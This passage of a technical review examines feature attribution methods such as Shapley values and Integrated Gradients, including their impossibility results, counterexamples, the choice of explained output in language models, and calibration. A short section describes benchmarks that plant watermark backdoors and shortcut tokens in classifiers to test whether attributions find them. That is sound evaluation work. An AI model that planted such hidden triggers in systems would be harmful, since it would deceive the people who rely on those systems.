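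Noé and colleagues use almost the same proof, and the two theorems are compatible because they use different definitions of addition. Biccari and colleagues state that their result depends on imposing the axioms with ordinary addition on the list of outputs. Their theorem requires a separate Shapley value for each output, whether the outputs are the class probabilities or the coordinates u and w. Converting the Shapley values for u and w back into a distribution gives the Shapley composition, which looks like a joint explanation only when it is read as a list of probabilities.

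A feature's Shapley composition can be computed from ordinary logit attributions by taking the feature's Shapley value for each class's logit, with averaging on the logit scale, and applying softmax to the resulting list. In the first example, the attributions of x₂ for cat, dog and fox are 0, 1 and 0. After adding 5x₂ to all logits, they are 5, 6 and 5. Softmax turns both lists into (0.212, 0.576, 0.212), because adding the same number to every entry does not change its output. A full set of logit attributions is therefore as informative as the Shapley compositions, as long as one compares classes and does not interpret any single logit alone. Noé and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs one explanation instead of one per class, but each run of a classifier returns all its logits, so the same runs can be used to compute the attributions for every class.

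With two classes, the single coordinate is the log-odds divided by √2, so a Shapley composition contains the same information as a Shapley value on log-odds. The choice between the two additions extends the earlier choice between log-odds and probability. Ordinary addition keeps the attributions in units of probability, but partial sums can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Aitchison's addition keeps every partial sum a valid distribution, but a feature's contribution then gives the factors by which the ratios between class probabilities change, and how much any probability rises or falls also depends on the current probabilities.

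## Counterexamples: what a method can satisfy and still mislead

So far, attributions of the same prediction have differed because they explained different outputs. But a method can also satisfy every axiom for a fixed output and still mislead its users. Most known examples apply to regression as well as classification, which suggests that the problem is with the axioms or with what people expect from them.

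### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Suppose a lender's model uses only the applicant's income. The probability of approval is 0.3 at the baseline income of 20,000 euros and 0.6 at the applicant's income of 50,000. By completeness, income gets an attribution of 0.3, and the applicant might conclude that earning more would help. But that attribution depends only on the probabilities at the two incomes. The probability could still be rising at 50,000, or it could have peaked at 40,000 and now be falling. Switching to log-odds doesn't help, because income then gets 1.25 in both cases.

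Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this observation in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They define completeness in the usual way for a reference distribution, but their "linearity" is narrower than usual. It applies only to feature-additive models, where each feature must get the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and the marginal form of the Shapley value have both properties.

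The theorem also requires a rich class of models. For any behaviour the user wants to test for near the input, the class must contain models that show that behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Sufficiently large ReLU networks, which compute piecewise linear functions, meet this condition. Some of the reference data must also lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

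Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution for the feature, some model in the class has both. The proof keeps the function fixed near the input and changes its slope elsewhere until the average output produces the desired attribution.

A user may need to decide from the attributions alone whether the output rises or falls with a feature. But a model whose output rises and one whose output falls can have identical attributions, so any decision rule has the same probability h of returning "falling" for both. The rule is therefore correct with probability h for the falling model and 1 − h for the rising one. These probabilities sum to 1, as they would for a coin toss, so no rule can guarantee better than guessing. The same holds for deciding whether a model responds to a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers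 who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect.

The claim that any attribution is possible requires an unbounded output, such as a logit. A Shapley value of 5 is impossible for a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. But with a fixed baseline, the argument about rising and falling models still works for probabilities, because each model can have the same probability at the baseline as at the input, which makes both attributions zero.

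### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the worst case over a class of models. It doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, because the attributions then reveal each feature's slope. It also doesn't cover the conditional form of the Shapley value. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result there, but it would need a different proof. Finally, the theorem concerns only the model's behaviour near the input. If the applicant instead asks what would happen if their income fell back to 20,000 euros, the attribution of 0.3 is exactly right.

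The failures also occur with ordinary functions. Suppose f = x² − x, the input is x = 1, and the reference values have an average of 0 and an average square of 0.75. The output is 0 and the average output over the reference values is 0.75, so x gets an attribution of −0.75, even though increasing x would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable reference data, the attribution has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of these models.

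They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. One task was regression, predicting the age of abalone, and the others were classification. They tested whether attributions could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

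The direct way to learn how a feature affects the output is to change it and run the model again. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of input. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. By the same formula, a single feature needs only a few runs, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features varied together.

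### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Another criticism, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), uses a logical definition of feature relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their input values keeps the class the same whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

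Suppose a classifier labels animals as cats, dogs or foxes using two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂. If x₁ = 1, the class is "cat". If x₁ = 0, the class is "dog" when x₂ = 0 and "fox" when x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees "cat", so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not.

Computing Shapley values for the predicted class itself requires assigning a number to each class. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), a later paper from the same group, uses −5, 1 and 3 for a classifier of this form. In this example, these numbers stand for dog, cat and fox, and unknown features are equally likely to be 0 or 1.

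| Known features | Possible classes | Average number |
|---|---|---|
| None | Dog, fox, cat, cat | 0 |
| x₁ | Cat, cat | 1 |
| x₂ | Fox, cat | 2 |
| Both | Cat | 1 |

Learning x₁ first raises the average from 0 to 1, and learning it second lowers the average from 2 to 1, so the Shapley value of x₁ is zero. The irrelevant feature x₂ receives the entire attribution of 1.

Shapley values computed from numeric class labels depend on how the classes are numbered, which is arbitrary. Suppose a classifier with two independent, uniform binary inputs returns "cat" when x₁ = 1, and otherwise returns "dog" when x₂ = 0 and "fox" when x₂ = 1. For the input (1, 1), numbering cat, dog and fox as 1, 2 and 3 gives x₁ a Shapley value of −7/8 and x₂ a value of 1/8. Numbering them 3, 1 and 2 changes the value for x₁ to 5/8 and leaves x₂ at 1/8. Explaining a single class avoids the problem. If the output is 1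 for "cat" and 0 for anything else, x₁ gets 1/2 and x₂ gets 0.

With two classes, the numbering hardly matters, because renumbering them only shifts and rescales the output, which multiplies every attribution by the same factor. But counterexamples still exist, and Huang and Marques-Silva's first ones are Boolean functions, which output only 0 or 1. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists the failures found in such functions, including cases in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score.

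The group then extended the result to regression. If the numbers for dog, cat and fox are replaced by predicted quantities of −1/2, 1 and 3/2, x₁ still gets zero and x₂ gets 1/4. Nobody can object that these numbers are arbitrary labels. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* also covers continuous and differentiable functions, and functions with a limit on how steep they can be. A smooth function that behaves like the small example is

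f = x₁ + (1 − x₁)(2x₂ − 1/2),

with both features uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At the input (1, 1), f equals 1 whatever x₂ is, as long as x₁ stays at 1. The average output is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with x₁ known and 1.25 with x₂ known, which again gives Shapley values of 0 and 1/4.

### Repairing the value function

In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) blame the value function for misleading scores and keep Shapley's formula. They show that a fixed baseline has the same problem as averaging. If the output is 1 when x₁ = 1 and 2x₂ otherwise, the baseline (0, 0) gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1 at the input (1, 1), even though x₁ = 1 makes the output 1 whatever the value of x₂. Létoffé et al. want scores that don't change when the classes are renumbered and that are zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant.

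The similarity version takes the cases that agree with the input on S and defines v(S) as the fraction for which the model predicts the same class as it does for the input. The guarantee version sets v(S) to 1 if the model predicts that class for all of these cases, and to 0 otherwise. In the cat example, the similarity version gives 1/2 and 0, and the guarantee version gives 1 and 0. Neither version requires assigning numbers to the classes.

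The similarity version can still give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score. For example, consider a rule that outputs "yes" only if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. At (1, 1) the output is "no", and x₁ = 1 alone guarantees it, so x₂ is irrelevant. The fraction of cases with the output "no" is 3/4 when neither feature is known, 1 when x₁ is known and 1/2 when x₂ is known, so x₁ scores 3/8 and x₂ scores −1/8. The guarantee version gives them 1 and 0, and Létoffé and colleagues prove that it always meets both requirements.

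In a test on six small decision trees, the ordinary SHAP program scored an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, while the program modified to use the similarity version never did. This is encouraging, but the trees came from the researchers' own earlier collection of counterexamples, and both programs only approximate the exact scores.

The guarantee version is NP-hard to compute, even for a family of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute. It is also all-or-nothing, so if a set of features fixes the class in all but one of a million cases, v is 0, the same as for a set that contains no information. The scores always sum to 1, whether the model's probability was 0.51 or 0.99. In effect, the repair explains a new output instead of the probability. Shapley's axioms hold for that output, but linearity no longer implies that a forest's scores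 are the average of its trees' scores.

### Competing standards of relevance

Létoffé and colleagues define scores as misleading when they conflict with logical relevance. A defender of Shapley values can reply that they were never designed to measure logical relevance. They measure changes in the average output, and in the regression example, learning that x₂ = 1 raises that average from 0.75 to 1.25. The scores also satisfy the dummy axiom, which applies only to features that never affect the output, because x₂ affects the output whenever x₁ = 0.

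This reply defends the formula, but the counterexamples are still a fair warning to anyone who reads a score of zero as "no influence on this prediction", as in the clinical-trial study.

Attributions can also be judged by statistical association instead of logical relevance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects to giving importance to variables that have no statistical association with the prediction target. Suppose a thermometer's reading is the patient's temperature plus an error caused by the room, and a second sensor measures that error. A good fever model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading is unrelated to fever, so by this standard it should get no importance. But the model depends on it, so it can be logically relevant. Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give such variables non-zero attributions. No method can satisfy both standards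 here, so users have to decide which one they need.

### Keeping only linearity

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that the axioms are too restrictive. If a model uses only one feature, completeness and the dummy axiom together assign that feature the whole change in output from the baseline. This rules out a natural local version of the dummy axiom, which would give a feature zero if it has no effect near the input. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and the baseline value of x₁ is negative. At x₁ = 10, no small change to any feature changes the output, so the local axiom would make every attribution zero, but completeness requires the attributions to sum to 1. The lending example misleads for the same reason, because a total measured from a distant baseline need not reflect what happens near the input.

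If a method also satisfies linearity, its attributions for a smooth model equal the model's gradient times the change in each feature, plus the attributions for a remainder. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that this second term is small if the model has little curvature and small changes to the model's outputs cause only small changes in its attributions. They conclude that the axioms push methods towards Gradient × Input, a simple method that can act like an edge detector on images.

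In the three-feature example, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agreed on the log-odds, which have no curvature, but disagreed on the probabilities, which are curved. The result is less convincing for ReLU networks, to which Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend it by smoothing the networks' sharp bends. As the smoothed network approaches the original, the curvature at each bend and the bound on the remainder both grow without limit.

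Their alternative keeps linearity and starts from the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. One first chooses the attributions for each box model. Sums of box models can approximate any continuous function, so linearity then determines the attributions for every continuous model. Each attribution is a weighted average of the model's outputs, although the weights may be negative and need not sum to 1.

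In the two-feature illustration, a feature gets credit for a box if its value lies within the box's range for that feature. The credit equals the length of the box's other side. Each attribution is therefore the average output with that feature fixed. For the smooth function above, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 1.25, so the irrelevant feature still comes first. Adding a constant to the output adds it to every attribution, which would be a problem for logits, where such a constant can be meaningless. Other weights avoid this, but the framework leaves the choice of weights to the user, much as Shapley's theorem leaves open the choice of v.

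The framework also requires models with nearly equal outputs to have nearly equal attributions. Shapley values with a fixed baseline meet this condition because they are weighted sums of outputs at finitely many inputs, but Integrated Gradients does not. Adding the ripple sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂))/100 to a model changes its output by at most 0.01, yet with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), it changes the attributions of x₁ and x₂ by +100 and −100.

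### What classification adds

The regression example becomes a two-class classifier if we read its values as log-odds. They are −1/2 at (0, 0), 3/2 at (0, 1) and 1 whenever x₁ = 1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.378, 0.818 and 0.731. If the classifier answers "yes" only when the probability is above 0.8, it follows the yes-or-no rule described earlier, so x₁ alone guarantees the "no" at (1, 1). The table gives the Shapley values for "yes", computed by averaging on the scale of each output.

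| Explained output | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 0.250 |
| Log-probability | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Probability | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| Decision (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") | −0.375 | 0.125 |

The exact zero occurs only on log-odds, but x₂ has the higher score in every row, and the same is true for any other increasing function of the log-odds. With two features, the score of x₁ minus that of x₂ equals the average output with only x₁ known minus the average with only x₂ known. Here this is half the difference between the outputs at (1, 1) and (0, 1), which is negative on any increasing scale. Explaining the decision gives x₁ the larger score in absolute value, but x₂ still gets a non-zero score.

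Attributions can mislead in both regression and classification because features interact and the method averages over unknown values. Classification adds other failures when the number being explained is partly arbitrary, such as a class number or a logit that can shift without changing any probability. Explaining the probability or log-odds of one class removes the arbitrary part, but not the failure shared with regression.

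## Experiments that change only the explained output

The reversals in the earlier sections came from small models built to show them. In trained networks, attributions might rank the inputs in much the same way for every output. To test this, researchers can keep the model, the inputs and the attribution method fixed and change only the output they explain.

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) ran this test on the language model OLMoE-1B-7B. A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens (words or pieces of words), and it writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. Nguyen had the model answer 120 questions from the public dataset Natural Questions in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen then used Integrated Gradients, with an all-zero embedding as the baseline, to explain the model's choice of answer tokens, taking the logit, the log-probability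 and the probability in turn as the explained output.

Nguyen compared the rankings of the prompt's tokens using Spearman's rank correlation and overlap. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Overlap is the share of the top five tokens that two rankings have in common.

| Outputs compared | Rank correlation | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
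| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

For comparison, Nguyen also changed which tokens could receive attribution. The earlier tokens of an answer are inputs when the model predicts the later ones, and they received 29% of the total absolute attribution, compared with 25% for the question. Excluding them gave a ranking of the prompt's tokens that correlated at 0.63 with the original ranking. Judging by this correlation, changing the explained output altered the ranking at least as much.

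### Why log-probability and probability disagree

The lowest correlation is between log-probability and probability, even though both always rank the candidate next tokens in the same order. Nguyen uses gradients to explain why the outputs rank the inputs differently. The gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the token's logit minus a weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. The subtracted average explains why the logit gives a different ranking. Lerma and Lucas showed that a logit can change without changing any probability. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability p.

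The gradient of a probability p is p times the gradient of log p. At any single input, the factor p is the same for every feature, but Integrated Gradients adds up gradients from many points between the baseline and the input, and p differs from point to point. Suppose token A alone raises the log-probability from −10 to −5 in the first half of the path, and token B alone raises it from −5 to −1 in the second half. Integrated Gradients then attributes 5 to A and 4 to B when it explains the log-probability, but 0.007 to A and 0.361 to B when it explains the probability, because the probability rises very little in the first half.

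Some methods therefore cannot show this disagreement. The gradient at a single input ranks the features identically for both outputs. Removing one token at a time also gives identical rankings, because the removal that leaves the lowest probability also leaves the lowest log-probability.

The same effect appears inside networks. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) scored neurons in two ways, by how much each one increased the probability of the correct word and by how much it increased the log-probability. Within a layer, both increases are measured from the same prediction, so the two scores must rank the neurons identically, but the relative scores of different layers differ. In Llama-7B, whose layers run from 0 to 31, the neurons with the highest probability scores all came from layers 23 to 31, while those with the highest log-probability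 scores came from layers 17 to 31. When Yu and Ananiadou moved the network's internal state from its initial to its final value in 60 equal steps, the log-probability rose steadily over the first 40 steps, and the probability rose mainly over the last 20.

They then switched off the ten highest-scoring neurons for each fact. The average probability of the correct word fell from 21.5% to 9.2% with the log-probability score and to 10.0% with the probability score. The two scores performed almost equally well on this test, even though they selected neurons from different layers.

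A factor that varies between terms has a larger effect in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which traces facts to training documents instead of input features. The methods it studies compare the gradient for a question with the gradient for each document, summed over the document's tokens. For a single token with probability p, the gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by 1 − p, so tokens that the model already predicts confidently add almost nothing to the sum, even when they state the fact.

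Yu and colleagues trained models on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. In one test, each fact had 50 documents, and irrelevant documents imitated the wording of the questions. A simple method using log-probability gradients placed only 1% of the right documents in its top 50. Switching to log-odds gradients raised this to 35%, and then averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 100%. Because the right documents were known, the test shows that log-odds work better than log-probabilities, but only for finding the documents that taught a fact.

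### How much of the disagreement is numerical error

Nguyen's correlations could be low partly because the attributions are inaccurate. Integrated Gradients approximates an integral with a finite sum, which is difficult for OLMoE because it is a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. The router can switch experts along the path from the baseline to the input, which makes the output jump. Gradients do not capture these jumps, so the proof of completeness, which uses the fundamental theorem of calculus, no longer applies.

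Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the logit, as a percentage of that change. The table gives the median over 60 questions. In the last column, the router keeps the experts it selected for the actual input.

| Steps | Router chooses again at every step | Router keeps its choices |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With only 20 steps, the gap for the normal router was 56%, so adding steps did not steadily reduce it. On a linear model, the same code satisfied completeness almost exactly, which makes a programming error unlikely. Holding the router's choices fixed removes most of the gap, but the model then runs with experts that the router would not have selected at the intermediate points.

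Nguyen does not state how many steps were used for the correlations, or how well two rankings for the same output agree when the number of steps changes. Noise alone could produce correlations like these. Suppose the three outputs share a single true ranking and their errors are independent. The standard formula for noisy measurements would then give all three figures if repeated rankings correlated at about 0.75 for the logit, 0.43 for the log-probability and 0.51 for the probability.

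The errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because all three attributions use the same model, and shared errors would raise the correlations. The example with tokens A and B also gives a mathematical reason to expect real differences. The choice of output therefore very probably reorders the tokens, but the change may be smaller than the correlations suggest. Repeating the comparison with fixed experts and several step counts would help to separate the effect of the output from that of the errors.

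### Completeness and perturbation tests

Attributions that fail completeness can still rank tokens usefully. A deletion test removes tokens in order of attribution and measures how quickly the output falls. An insertion test puts them back in the same order. Nguyen's rankings beat random orders for 91% of the answer tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. The size of the completeness gap correlated only weakly with success (−0.26 and −0.22).

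The two criteria can disagree because completeness depends on the sum of the attributions, while deletion and insertion depend on their order. Multiplying every attribution by ten breaks completeness but leaves the order unchanged. Giving the whole change in output to a randomly chosen token satisfies completeness but produces a useless ranking. A random order is also a weak baseline, so these results do not show that the rankings are accurate.

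Nguyen notes that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers only methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, so it does not apply to Integrated Gradients on this model. But breaking one of the theorem's conditions does not make attributions more informative.

A perturbation test also requires choosing an output to measure. Nguyen recommends measuring the output that the attributions explain, which is a fair way to compare methods. It can't show which output to explain, because attributions for different outputs are then tested on different measurements.

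Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, explained a summarising model through the log-probability of its original summary, and also through scores for how similar a new summary is to the original. They tested each set of attributions by removing the parts of the text it ranked highest and measuring the drop in three of these outputs. In two of the three tests, the best attributions were generally those for the output being measured, although the log-probability attributions did well in all three. In a survey of 88 practitioners, however, significantly more thought the summaries were explained faithfully by BERTScore, one of the similarity scores, than by log-probability. The participants could not check the explanations against the model, so the survey measured what they found convincing.

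Experiments that change only the explained output can show that a ranking depends on that output. Choosing an output requires a reason based on its meaning or intended use. For example, *Every Component Is a Lookup* measures the probability in its deletion tests because a token's logit can fall while its probability rises, if the other logits fall further. This is a good reason to reject the raw logit, and it doesn't depend on how well any attribution performs.

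### Adding attributions over the tokens of an answer

People usually want to explain a whole answer, not a single token. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the earlier tokens. A prompt word's log-probability attribution for the whole answer is therefore the sum of its attributions for the separate tokens, as with the click and the purchase in the earlier example.

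This does not work for the probability or the log-odds. Suppose an answer has two tokens and only one word in the prompt can vary. That word raises the probability of the first token from 0.1 to 0.5 and that of the second from 0.2 to 0.8, so the probability of the whole answer rises from 0.02 to 0.4. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the full change in probability, which is 0.4 for the first token, 0.6 for the second and 0.38 for the whole answer.

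| Explained output | First token | Second token | Sum | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 1.61 | 1.39 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Log-odds | 2.20 | 2.77 | 4.97 | 3.49 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the property in the first row to adapt a SHAP library routine that explains each output token separately. They add up the token attributions to explain a whole summary. *DeltaTrace* divides the summed log-probability of any chosen stretch of the answer among the prompt's tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) explains the log-probability of an answer and then the log-probability of the model's stated reasons for it, to check whether both rely on the same words in the prompt.

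The sum is valid only if every calculation uses the same baseline and keeps the earlier answer tokens as the model wrote them. It therefore explains why the model assigned this answer a high probability, but doesn't predict what the model would write if a word were missing from the prompt. The attributions must also keep their signs. A word with attributions of +2 and −2 for two tokens has no net effect on the answer's log-probability, but its absolute attributions add up to 4.

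Log-probability also gives heavy weight to unlikely tokens. A prompt word that raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand gets a score of 6.9, while one that raises it from 50% to nearly 100% gets only 0.69. A single rare name can therefore dominate the explanation of a long answer. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues do, makes answers of different lengths easier to compare but does not change the ranking of prompt words within one answer.

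### A log ratio for each word in the prompt

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, also explain the log-probability of a whole response. Their score for a token in the prompt is

log( P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with this token unknown) ).

This is the information difference from the section on naive Bayes, applied to a prompt. The denominator is the average probability of the response when the gap is filled with each token in the model's vocabulary, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to that token given the rest of the prompt. Nguyen's attributions instead compare the prompt with one fixed baseline.

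Suppose only two words could fill the gap, and they are equally likely. Each of the response's two tokens has a probability of 0.8 with the actual word and 0.2 with the alternative. The response then has a probability of 0.64 or 0.04, which average to 0.34, so the word's score is log(0.64/0.34) = 0.63. Averaging log-probabilities instead of probabilities would give 1.39, so the scale used for averaging matters here too.

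These scores add up over the tokens of the response only if we update the weights after each token. The first token contributes log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. It also raises the probability of the actual word to 80%, so the second token contributes only 0.16, which gives the correct total of 0.63. If we kept the original weights, each token would contribute 0.47, for a total of 0.94.

The average in the denominator includes the actual word, which caps the word's score. If the rest of the prompt gives that word a probability of 90%, its score cannot exceed log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, even if replacing the word would reverse the answer. The score therefore measures what a word adds to the rest of the prompt, much like the conditional form of the value function.

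A negative score means that the response would be more probable on average if the token were unknown. In one prompt, a small Llama model split the heading "Passage" into two tokens, and the second had a negative score. Changing the heading to "Sentence" led to a more coherent answer, so the score had helped identify a part of the prompt worth fixing.

Shilpika and colleagues compared their method with five others on six models and seven prompts, and report that it did better or nearly as well in most cases. Seven prompts is a small sample, and the methods differ in much more than the explained output, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the log ratio. Their method also takes a lot of computation because it tries the whole vocabulary in every position.

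### Planted triggers and shortcuts

An older approach trains a network to use a known feature and checks whether attributions find it. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers to assign any picture with a certain watermark to a chosen class. They used small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and larger photographs (ImageNet). With a half-transparent watermark, the networks put at least 99.8% of marked pictures in the chosen class. Their accuracy on unmarked pictures was at most 1.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks.

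Yang and colleagues ran nine attribution methods on the logit and on the probability of the planted class. They selected as many top-ranked pixels as the watermark contains and used two main measures. Trigger recall is the share of the watermark's pixels that were selected. The attack success rate is how often the network still chose the planted class after they replaced the selected pixels with those of the clean picture, so a lower rate means a better attribution. They plot the differences in results between the two outputs but don't give numerical values.

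| Family of methods | Output that worked better |
|---|---|
| Class activation maps (Grad-CAM, FullGrad) | Probability |
| Gradients at or near the input (three methods) | Logit for trigger recall, no consistent winner for attack success |
| Path methods (Integrated Gradients and three relatives) | Logit |

No output was best for every family, so a result for Grad-CAM is weak evidence about which output to explain with Integrated Gradients. Yang and colleagues also measured how far replacing the pixels restored the network's original logits and probabilities. Each family's best output was the same on both scales, so it is unlikely that each output scored best only when measured on its own scale.

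The difference between logits and probabilities shrank as the number of classes grew, which Yang and colleagues attribute to softmax. However, the three datasets also differ in image size and content, and the ImageNet network was larger, so the number of classes may not be the cause. The paper is also inconsistent about which output the path methods explained in its later ranking of all nine methods. They explained logits according to the main text, but probabilities according to the appendix.

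In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added special tokens to film reviews and online comments so that these tokens determined the label, then checked whether they ranked first in the attributions. They tested plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients, each on both logits and probabilities, and warned that such choices may have a significant effect.

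Apart from rounding errors, this choice can change the results in their setup only for Integrated Gradients. The classifiers have two classes, so for the first two methods the choice only introduces a factor of p(1 − p). This factor leaves the order of the tokens unchanged, and the measures used depend only on that order.

Trigger recall and the attack success rate also depend only on the order of the attributions, so they cannot detect attributions of the wrong size. Suppose a watermark raises the probability of the planted class from 1% to 99%. With the clean picture as the baseline, the attributions of the watermark's pixels should sum to 0.98 on the probability scale and about 9.2 on the log-odds scale. A method could be far off either total and still find every pixel of the watermark.

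## What calibration can and cannot check

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but does not test whether the model's output is accurate. If a network gives a picture a probability of 0.99, the attributions sum to 0.99 minus the baseline probability, even if only 60% of the pictures given that probability belong to the class. Checking the 0.99 requires comparing the network's predictions with labels.

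### Identities that hold for any function

Completeness and linearity are identities about functions, and their proofs don't use labels. Both hold exactly whether or not the model is well calibrated, so observed outcomes can't confirm or refute either property.

Suppose a lender knows whether each applicant has missed a payment (x₁) and whether they have started a new job (x₂). The four combinations are equally common. The default rate is 10% for applicants who have done neither, 50% for those who have only missed a payment, 30% for those who have only started a new job and 70% for those who have done both.

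Averaging two calibrated models can produce an uncalibrated one, even when the attributions satisfy linearity. For example, one calibrated model uses only missed payments and predicts a default risk of 0.2 or 0.6. Another uses only new jobs and predicts 0.3 or 0.5. For an applicant with a missed payment and a new job, the first model's attributions are 0.2 for the missed payment and 0 for the new job, and the second model's are 0 and 0.1. If the lender averages the two models, the attributions are 0.1 and 0.05, as linearity requires. But the averaged model predicts a risk of 0.55 for this applicant, when 70% of such applicants default.

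### When the value function is a frequency

Calibration can help show whether the quantity being divided is a real frequency. If the label Y is 1 when a case belongs to the class and 0 when it does not, the average of Y over a group is the class frequency in that group, so P(Y = 1 | X) is the expected value of Y given the features. In this sense, predicting a class probability is a regression problem with a 0/1 target.

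Suppose that the model is perfect, so that f(X) = P(Y = 1 | X). The conditional form of v(S) averages f over the cases that share the known features, which gives

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S ] = E[ E[Y | X] | X_S ] = E[ Y | X_S ] = P(Y = 1 | X_S),

where X_S stands for the features in S. The third step is the law of total expectation: the average of subgroup averages, weighted by subgroup size, is the average of the whole group. For applicants with a missed payment, the perfect model's predictions of 0.5 and 0.7 average to 0.6, and 60% of these applicants do default.

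Kelen and colleagues use the same steps for regression, where training on squared error pushes the model towards the expected value of the target. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) derives the same value function from the laws of probability. Given a distribution of the features and a prediction for every complete input, the conditional average is the only prediction from a subset of the features that is consistent with both.

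The marginal form of v(S) may not equal the frequency in any group when the features are dependent. Suppose that 40% of applicants have both facts, 40% have neither and 10% have each fact alone, with the same default rates as before. Among applicants with a missed payment, 80% also have a new job, so 66% of them default. The marginal form instead uses the whole population's 50% for new jobs, which gives 0.60. Epidemiologists would call this a standardised rate. It is meaningful, but a gap between it and the observed 66% is not evidence of an error in the model.

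With a fixed baseline, v(S) is the model's output for one artificial input, which may not match any real case. Researchers can compare such outputs with labels if they alter labelled cases in the same way, for instance by blacking out parts of photographs whose class they know.

The link to frequencies also requires averaging probabilities rather than log-odds, as the hybrid output does before converting the average to log-odds. If the four combinations are again equally common, 40% of all applicants default, but the perfect model's average log-odds is −0.55, which corresponds to a probability of 0.37.

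### Why ordinary calibration is too weak

The derivation assumed that f(X) is the true probability given all the features, but calibration requires much less. A calibrated model only has to be right on average among cases that receive the same prediction. *Scaffolding Sets* (2021) expresses this as a condition on the average of Y − f(X) at each value of f(X), and notes that a small calibration error does not imply high accuracy.

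A model that gives every applicant a risk of 0.4 is calibrated, because 40% of them default, but its attributions are all zero. The table compares this model with others for the same applicants. The predictions are for applicants with neither a missed payment nor a new job, only a missed payment, only a new job, and both. These four groups are again equally common. The attributions are Shapley values for an applicant with both.

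| Model | Predicted risks | Calibrated? | Missed payment | New job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequencies | 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Constant | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Payment only | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 | Yes | 0.20 | 0 |
| Reversed job effect | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 | Yes | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Added interaction | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.8 | No | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The model with the reversed job effect is calibrated even though it predicts a lower risk for applicants with a new job, who in fact default more often. It predicts 0.4 both for applicants with neither fact, of whom 10% default, and for applicants with both, of whom 70% default, and the two errors cancel. The attribution of −0.05 correctly describes this model, but anyone who took it as a fact about borrowers would get the direction of the effect wrong.

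For v(S) to equal the class frequency given X_S, the model must satisfy

E[ Y − f(X) | X_S ] = 0.

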